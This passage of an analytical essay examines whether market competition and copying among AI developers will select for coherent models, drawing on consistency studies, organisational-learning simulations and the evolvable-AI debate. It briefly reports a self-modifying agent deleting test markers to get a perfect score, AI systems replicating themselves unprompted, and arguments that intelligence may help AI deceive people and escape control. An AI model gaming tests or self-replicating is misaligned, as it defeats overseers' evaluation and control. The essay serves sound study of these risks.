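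Hägele and colleagues found that scale does not reliably reduce inconsistency between runs either. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficult questions explain some of this, since they take longer. But among answers to the same question, the longer ones were still more inconsistent and about as accurate.

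In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when answers become less scattered. If one model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a second has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 20, error-incoherence is 40% for the first and 67% for the second, even though the second has half the variance. A customer would prefer the second model because its total error is 30 rather than 100.

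These results don't necessarily conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, because having a model reason is different from comparing its longer answers with its shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4.

### Whether incoherent models lose anything

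The studies above measured choices, not whether incoherent models lose users, money or descendants, so they do not test the advantage premise directly. Buchanan and Foster argue that a trading partner could systematically extract wealth from the owner of a model with circular preferences, but they did not test such trades. Their models also had few circular preferences to exploit. A worthless third option affected the models' choices only when they were nearly indifferent between the other two, so each mistaken choice would have been only slightly worse by the model's own standards.

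Takenami, Huang and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025). They instructed AI sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations and found that the anchors influenced language models much as they influence people. Reasoning models were less susceptible. In a real market, a buyer's agent with this weakness could pay too much, but its owner would switch to another model only after noticing the loss and tracing it to the agent.

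Differences in capability complicate any comparison of sales. Wang and colleagues' more capable models generally had fewer cycles, so customers who cared only about capability would also tend to abandon the models with more cycles.

The link between capability and coherence nearly disappears on Ajayi and colleagues' test. Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of sequences and GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 58.6%, although Llama 3.1 8B scores 12 and GPT-5.4 scores 57 on the general capability index that Wang and colleagues use. OpenAI evidently built a much more capable model without removing this kind of incoherence. A fair test of the premise would compare models of similar price and capability, and check whether the more consistent ones later gained more users or derivatives.

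Some inconsistencies may have no practical effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured coherent rankings of outcomes in seven models, then offered each model a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome as a consequence of its work. Essays, translations and other work were no better when the model preferred the consequence. If a ranking does not affect a model's work, contradictions in the ranking may not either. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, so the rankings do predict some decisions.

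Inconsistency between runs is more likely to harm customers, because it causes failed tasks. Even so, it can be less harmful than consistent error. Suppose one model fails any task 20% of the time at random, while another always fails the same 20% of tasks. If a program can check the result, two attempts raise the first model's success rate to 96%, but the second model's stays at 80%. Customers would then have reason to choose the less consistent model. Repetition doesn't help when an agent's first mistake is irreversible, such as sending money to the wrong person.

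### A flaw that every competitor shares

Even a very expensive flaw gives no competitor a relative disadvantage if they all share it and lose equally. Suppose ten AI products would each earn $100 a day, but a shared inconsistency costs each of them $30. Each then earns $70 and has a relative success (w) of 1, as it would without the flaw, although the industry loses $300 a day.

Now suppose one of the ten products lacks the flaw. It earns $100 while the average is $73, so its relative success is 1.37 and the others' is 0.96. The flaw costs the other nine no more than before, but it now lowers their relative success. Models that share a base, or whose errors coincide for other reasons, could be in the same position as the ten products when all of them had the flaw.

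A shared flaw can still influence who wins if it costs some competitors a larger share of their earnings. Suppose two products would earn $100 and $50, and the flaw costs each of them $30. They earn $70 and $20, and the higher-earning product's share of the total rises from 67% to 78%. Competition then favours the product that can better afford the flaw, but both still have it.

The main reply is that AI models also compete with people and with ordinary software that follows fixed rules, and customers can go back to employing people or use that software. If a human-run service earns $80 a day while the ten AI products earn $70, work will move to the humans. This selects against incoherent AI, but it makes AI less common without making any AI product more coherent, unless developers respond by repairing the flaw.

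People and software can also exploit the flaw directly, which is more profitable when many products have it. Suppose finding an exploit costs $100 and using it yields $20 per product. Finding it isn't worthwhile for one product, but it yields $200 from ten with the same flaw. Omohundro's limit, that competitive pressure acts only on flaws somebody is exploiting, is therefore less reassuring when many products share a flaw. The losses would give every developer a reason to fix it, but would not favour one developer over another if all lost equally.

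Developers may be able to protect an agent from a money pump without changing its model. Ordinary software could record the agent's trades and block any purchase that would return it to its starting position with less money, even though the model would still have circular preferences. Customers would then be choosing between agents with better or worse safeguards, so the contradictions in the model would matter less to its sales.

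A single entrant without the incumbents' $30 flaw can restore competition between models, even if it is worse in other ways. If its other weaknesses reduce its earnings by 20%, from $100 to $80, it still earns more than the incumbents, which earn $70. If those weaknesses cost it more than $30, it earns less than they do despite being more coherent.

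## Where new variation comes from, and whether it is enough

Someone has to build the entrant without the shared flaw. If developers only made exact copies of existing systems, no such entrant would appear. In practice, they also train new models, and their copies often differ from the originals. Selection for coherence can continue if new models and inexact copies add differences about as fast as copying removes them.

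### Learning too quickly from a shared code

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates a version of this problem in an organization whose 50 members hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions. The members start with a random mix of right, wrong and blank beliefs. The organization's shared rules and accepted wisdom, called its code, start out blank. In each round, a member who disagrees with the code's answer to a question adopts that answer with a fixed probability, p. The code moves towards the majority view of the members who have more right answers than it does.

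The code can therefore learn only from members who disagree with it. Suppose it has the wrong answer to one question and 20 members have the right one. If p is 0.1, about 16 of the 20 will still have the right answer after two rounds. If p is 0.9, probably none will, so the code can no longer learn the right answer from them.

In March's simulations, organizations whose members learned slowly from the code ended up knowing more than those whose members learned quickly. Knowledge was highest when members learned slowly and the code learned quickly. Once everyone agreed, learning stopped, even if some of their answers were wrong.

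March then replaced some members at random in each round with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But where members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover still raised the organization's knowledge, because newcomers who disagreed with the code were sometimes right. Turnover mattered even more when the right answers changed over time. Without it, everyone soon agreed, and their knowledge then went out of date.

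The closest equivalent to March's code among AI developers is their common set of designs and training recipes. A model trained from scratch is something like a newcomer, but less independent, because its developer has usually read the same papers as everyone else and its training data may include text that existing models wrote. In March's account, members who know more than the code can also be identified, whereas AI developers have no such way to tell which models are more coherent.

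A simple calculation shows how much variation survives when copying and innovation happen together. In each round, let every developer close a fraction k of the gap to the leader and then make independent changes that add v to the variance of incoherence. Copying multiplies the existing variance by (1 − k)², so the variance V settles where

V = (1 − k)²V + v, which gives V = v / (1 − (1 − k)²)

If k is 0.1, V is 5.3 times v, and if k is 0.5, V is 1.3 times v. With full copying, V equals v because only the latest changes distinguish the developers. In the four-developer market, the variance of incoherence started at 0.065. If new changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, v is 0.01, and closing half the gap each round keeps the variance at about 0.013. Other things being equal, selection for coherence would be about a fifth as strong as at the start, but it would not stop.

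### Whether slower sharing helps

March's result suggests that developers might do better if they saw less of one another's work. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents working on the same complex problem. Each agent copied a contact's solution if it was better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. When all the agents could see one another, they improved fastest at first because the best early solution spread immediately, but after that they were all refining the same solution. Agents that could see only a few neighbours improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, because several approaches survived long enough for agents to develop them.

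Experiments with people produced the opposite result. *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than those with slower networks, even though the problem was complex in a way that should have favoured slow networks. Mason and Watts's explanation was that people chose for themselves whether to copy or explore, and their network affected that choice, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better neighbour.

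AI developers form a fast network, at least for published designs such as DeepSeek's sparse attention. But they don't copy as automatically as the simulated agents do. Moonshot, for example, tried many alternatives before it settled on DeepSeek-V3's structure. Fast sharing does the most harm if developers stop trying alternatives as soon as a rival's design is available.

In both studies, the searchers could also see how good each solution was. Developers can see how well a system scores on a benchmark, but mostly not how coherent it is. A fast network would therefore spread coherent designs quickly only if they also scored well on something developers can see.

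### Imitation that creates differences

Copying doesn't always make competitors more alike. In *Revisiting the Imitation Assumption*, Posen and Martignoni (2018) found in simulations that imitation can increase differences in firms' performance, although strategy researchers usually assume that it reduces them.

Copying errors are one way imitation could create new variation. Suppose success requires getting five decisions right, and ten firms each have at least one wrong. They all copy the leader, reproducing each decision correctly 90% of the time. On average, about six will get all five right and match the leader (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and the other four will gain nothing. Imperfect copying has then produced large differences in performance among firms that had all performed equally badly.

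Developers who reconstruct a training recipe from a published description could diverge in the same way. One might reproduce the whole recipe and get a model with consistent priorities, while another misses a step and gets a model with conflicting ones. Selection could then act on the difference if customers or tests detected it.

A copying error is much more likely to make a model worse than to improve it, although Alchian pointed out that firms sometimes innovate by accident when they imitate badly. If accidents were the only source of new designs, selection would mostly remove bad copies and would rarely find a system more coherent than the leader's.

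### Sources of variation in AI

Developers can also introduce differences deliberately, at several stages:

- A new pretraining run produces a new base model. Hidden preferences barely passed through number lists between separately trained models, which suggests that separate runs differ a good deal internally.
- Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning change an existing model's weights. Buchanan and Foster gave the same Llama model two very different attitudes to risk. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed altered a model's biases.
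- Prompts and settings change behaviour without changing the weights. GPT-5.4, for example, did better on Ajayi and colleagues' test when it reasoned before answering.
- Surrounding software, such as a program that blocks circular trades, can stop an agent from acting on inconsistent preferences that its model still has.

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, but anyone who uses one can write a new prompt. Most people can therefore change a model's behaviour only by methods that leave most of its inherited traits in place.

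Hendrycks expects demand to keep AI systems varied, because individuals will want assistants adapted to their own needs, while armed forces and companies will want systems for other purposes. He also notes that a group of different AI systems makes better decisions than a single one. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for three copies of one model. Buyers who combine models therefore have a reason to pay for one that differs from the rest, which partly counteracts copying.

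Specialization gives the selection argument less support, because the variation premise requires differences among systems that compete for the same work. A maths tutor and a system for planning military supplies may differ greatly in coherence, but nobody chooses between them, so the more coherent one can't take the other's customers.

### Twenty agents on one model

Agents that share all their weights have the least room to differ, so they are the hardest case for the variation premise. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round they had to do a calculation such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) without a calculator. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One of the two markets fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for every token they wrote.

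Under these rules, an agent broke even in the first market if it got 80% of its sums right, and in the second if it wrote 100 tokens a round. The original agents got about 37% right and wrote about 310 tokens a round, so the average agent would have gone bankrupt in five rounds in either market.

New variation came from asking the same model to rewrite a successful agent's prompt "with variation", without mentioning markets, accuracy or length. Accuracy still rose to 94% in the first market and fell to 10% in the second, where average output dropped from 309 tokens to 160. Late prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the second began "You are a silent calculator".

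Rewriting may have changed the agents even without selection. Accuracy rose to 67% in the neutral condition, a set of control runs without money in which the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. The rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.12), but ten runs could easily miss a real effect. Perhaps the model tends to add careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. If so, part of the improvement in the first market belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The second market is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting seems to raise it.

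Of the twenty founding prompts, some left no descendants:

| Condition | Founders with descendants at the end | Largest family's share of the final agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.7 | 32% |
| Fines for wrong answers | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges per token | 1.3 | 93% |

Two thirds of the founders in the neutral condition disappeared by chance alone. So if most AI products descend from a few models, that does not by itself show that those models were better.

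Selection continued even as founders were lost, because every copy was changed. At the end, the average agent in the second market still wrote 160 tokens, so it spent 60 units a round more than it earned. Bankruptcies made room for about two new prompts a round, so members of a single family could continue to differ. With exact copying, no agent could have had a better prompt than the best of the original twenty. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test exact copying, which would have shown how much of the change depended on new variation.

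More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, an artificial ecosystem that began with a single program. Its descendants copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that did only part of the work of copying themselves and relied on their neighbours for the rest. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites. A population of identical systems can therefore become varied if copying is imperfect and continues for long enough.

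Arithmetic accuracy was unusually easy to change through prompts, because it depended heavily on whether an agent wrote out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with output length at 0.82. Some kinds of coherence might be as easy to change, for example with a prompt that gives an agent a fixed order of priorities and tells it to check each decision against them. But selection among prompts can't remove a contradiction in the weights that persists under every prompt anyone tries.

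Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators examine both a model and the whole agentic system around it for the ability to evolve. The arithmetic market supports this, since behaviour there changed drastically while the weights stayed the same.

### Exchange between rivals

Developers can also get variation by combining parts taken from several rivals. Researchers disagree about whether this horizontal copying, from contemporaries instead of ancestors, strengthens or weakens selection.

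Hendrycks, who counts imitation as a form of inheritance, uses web browsers to illustrate evolution outside biology. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft abandoned Internet Explorer and built its new browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology. Hendrycks takes this to show how successfully Chrome spread. Microsoft's decision increased inheritance, but it also reduced variation by leaving users with fewer kinds of browser to choose from.

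Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, argue that horizontal copying makes AI a less typical case of natural selection. They adopt Godfrey-Smith's view that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most typical cases, traits pass only from parents to offspring, so lineages form a tree with separate branches. When developers share improvements freely, lineages merge and natural selection "loses traction". Selection also loses traction when engineers replace a design wholesale instead of changing it in small steps.

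The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think exchange could speed up evolution. Their paper *Evolvable AI* appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. According to The Brighter Side of News, it describes how AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes through adapters (small added sets of weights) and by merging the weights of several models. Language models could also draw on public code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains the paper's comparison with bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene that another lineage has already evolved, without waiting for the right mutation.

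These positions are compatible if they concern selection on different things. When a resistance gene moves between species, their lineages become harder to separate, but the gene itself spreads faster. Likewise, if developers exchange adapters and attention mechanisms, competition may select less among whole lineages of models and more among components. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's related point that selection in machine learning operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems trying to survive. Drexler adds that one AI product may call on dozens of specialized models for short tasks. Two products could then use the same models but differ in coherence because their makers combined them differently.

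Selection among components is less useful for coherence, which depends on how the parts fit together. Imagine a product that scores 50 on a test. Adding adapter X or adapter Y alone raises the score to 60, but the two conflict, so a product with both scores 55. If half of all products already have Y, adding X raises the score by 10 in products without Y and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The average gain is 2.5, so X gets a good reputation and keeps spreading, even to products it makes worse. Competition among whole products would favour those with only one adapter. A developer can avoid the problem by testing X on its own product, as Zhipu did with borrowed attention methods, if the test detects the conflict.

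### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich put more weight on the point that people select AI systems, much as breeders select dogs. They call this domestication. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, they add, since an army could select for lethality.

The April paper's abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, similarly contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less confident that breeders will stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their point that thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control. Selecting AI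 systems for intelligence may make them harder to control, because intelligence can help a system deceive people and escape.

Boudry answered in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in Quillette, and then with a shorter commentary in PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper exaggerated how close it was. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the possible harm is too serious to wait for certainty. They noted that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting. They also argued that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

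Boudry replied that breeders had selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. He also objected that precaution has its own downsides, citing opposition to nuclear power. He still supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

The point about judging behaviour matters most for coherence. Suppose one model seriously contradicts itself in one conversation in 10,000 and a second model never does. A developer that tests each model in 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the contradiction. The second model is better, but the developer will usually have no reason to choose it. Boudry is right that dog breeders faced a similar limit, but a dog's rare faults affect one household, while the first model would contradict itself about 1,000 times in ten million conversations.

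Nobody in this exchange measured how much AI systems differ in coherence or how many traits rivals take from one another. The April paper recommends tracking the origins of adapters and merged models to control what AI systems inherit. The same records would help with the second question by showing how much of a model came from its developer's earlier systems and how much from rivals.

### Improvement without existing variants

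People who direct evolution can also improve a system without waiting for a better one to appear. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao compare this kind of improvement with selection. They use Brennan and Lo's model, in which members of a lineage inherit a probability f of taking action a. If all members face the same conditions, the lineage grows fastest when f equals the probability that a succeeds.

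In their numerical example, that probability changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Only one individual in 10,000 already has an f of 0.6, and all the others have 0.4. Lo and Zhao then count the generations the population needs to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses through having the wrong f:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
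| Selection, learning and a search that tries one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone needs variants that already exist. By the paper's formula, each tenfold cut in the initial number of adapted individuals adds about 28 generations, and if there are none, the population never adapts. With inherited learning, unadapted individuals close 10% of their remaining gap to 0.6 in each generation and pass on the improvement, so the population recovers even if no individual started at 0.6. As the individuals become more alike, selection among them weakens, but learning continues to improve them.

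The last two rows add another kind of variation, among the changes that a single lineage tries. A developer can produce this variation without competitors. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They tried different approaches and built on one another's promising results. In about 88 hours they proved that solutions can break down in finite time under smooth external forcing, and they spent another 17 hours checking the proof by computer. A proof checker reliably shows whether each attempt is correct, which tests of coherence do not.

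The model's learners have a similar advantage, because Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves them in the right direction. When they replace the correct target with a wrong one, the learners converge on the wrong behaviour, and their scores against that target improve as they do. Trying more variants gets them there sooner. Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents modify their own code, when one agent got a perfect score on a test for imaginary tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

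The population can still recover from a wrong target if some individuals already have the right behaviour, because they eventually outgrow the rest. But learning towards a target that is nearly right makes this very slow. If the correct value is 0.6 and the target is 0.5, a majority that moves from 0.4 to 0.5 removes about three quarters of its loss in growth, and so three quarters of the adapted minority's advantage. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a minority that starts at one in 10,000 would need about 110 generations to become half the population if the majority did not learn, about 460 if the majority learned towards 0.5, and about 1,800 if it learned towards 0.55.

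If AI developers had a fairly good measure of coherence, they could train against it and remove most of the incoherence it detects. The remaining differences in coherence between their systems might be too small for competition to act on.

### Differences in what developers measure

The variation premise is correct about improvement through competition, but developers can also improve coherence by comparing their own candidates. If ten developers each train five candidates, test them for consistency and release the best, all ten products may become more coherent every year while remaining as coherent as one another. Differences among competitors would explain none of this improvement, though competition might still motivate it if inconsistent products lost business to people or ordinary software.

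This kind of improvement depends on the tests, so differences among competitors matter again. For example, all ten developers might adopt a test that rewards a model for giving the same answer each time. Their models would become very repeatable but could keep the same circular preferences. An eleventh developer that tested for circular preferences could build a more coherent product and win customers, if those preferences harmed customers enough for them to notice. If the eleventh had copied the others' test, the circular preferences would probably remain.

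Tests are easy to copy, and developers often publish benchmarks so that others will use them. Developers that use the same model to judge outputs also miss the same errors. Developers could therefore use many different weights, prompts and tools and still all keep an inconsistency that none of their tests detects. But ten developers with nearly identical models could all remove it quickly if one of them found it and published a test that the others adopted.
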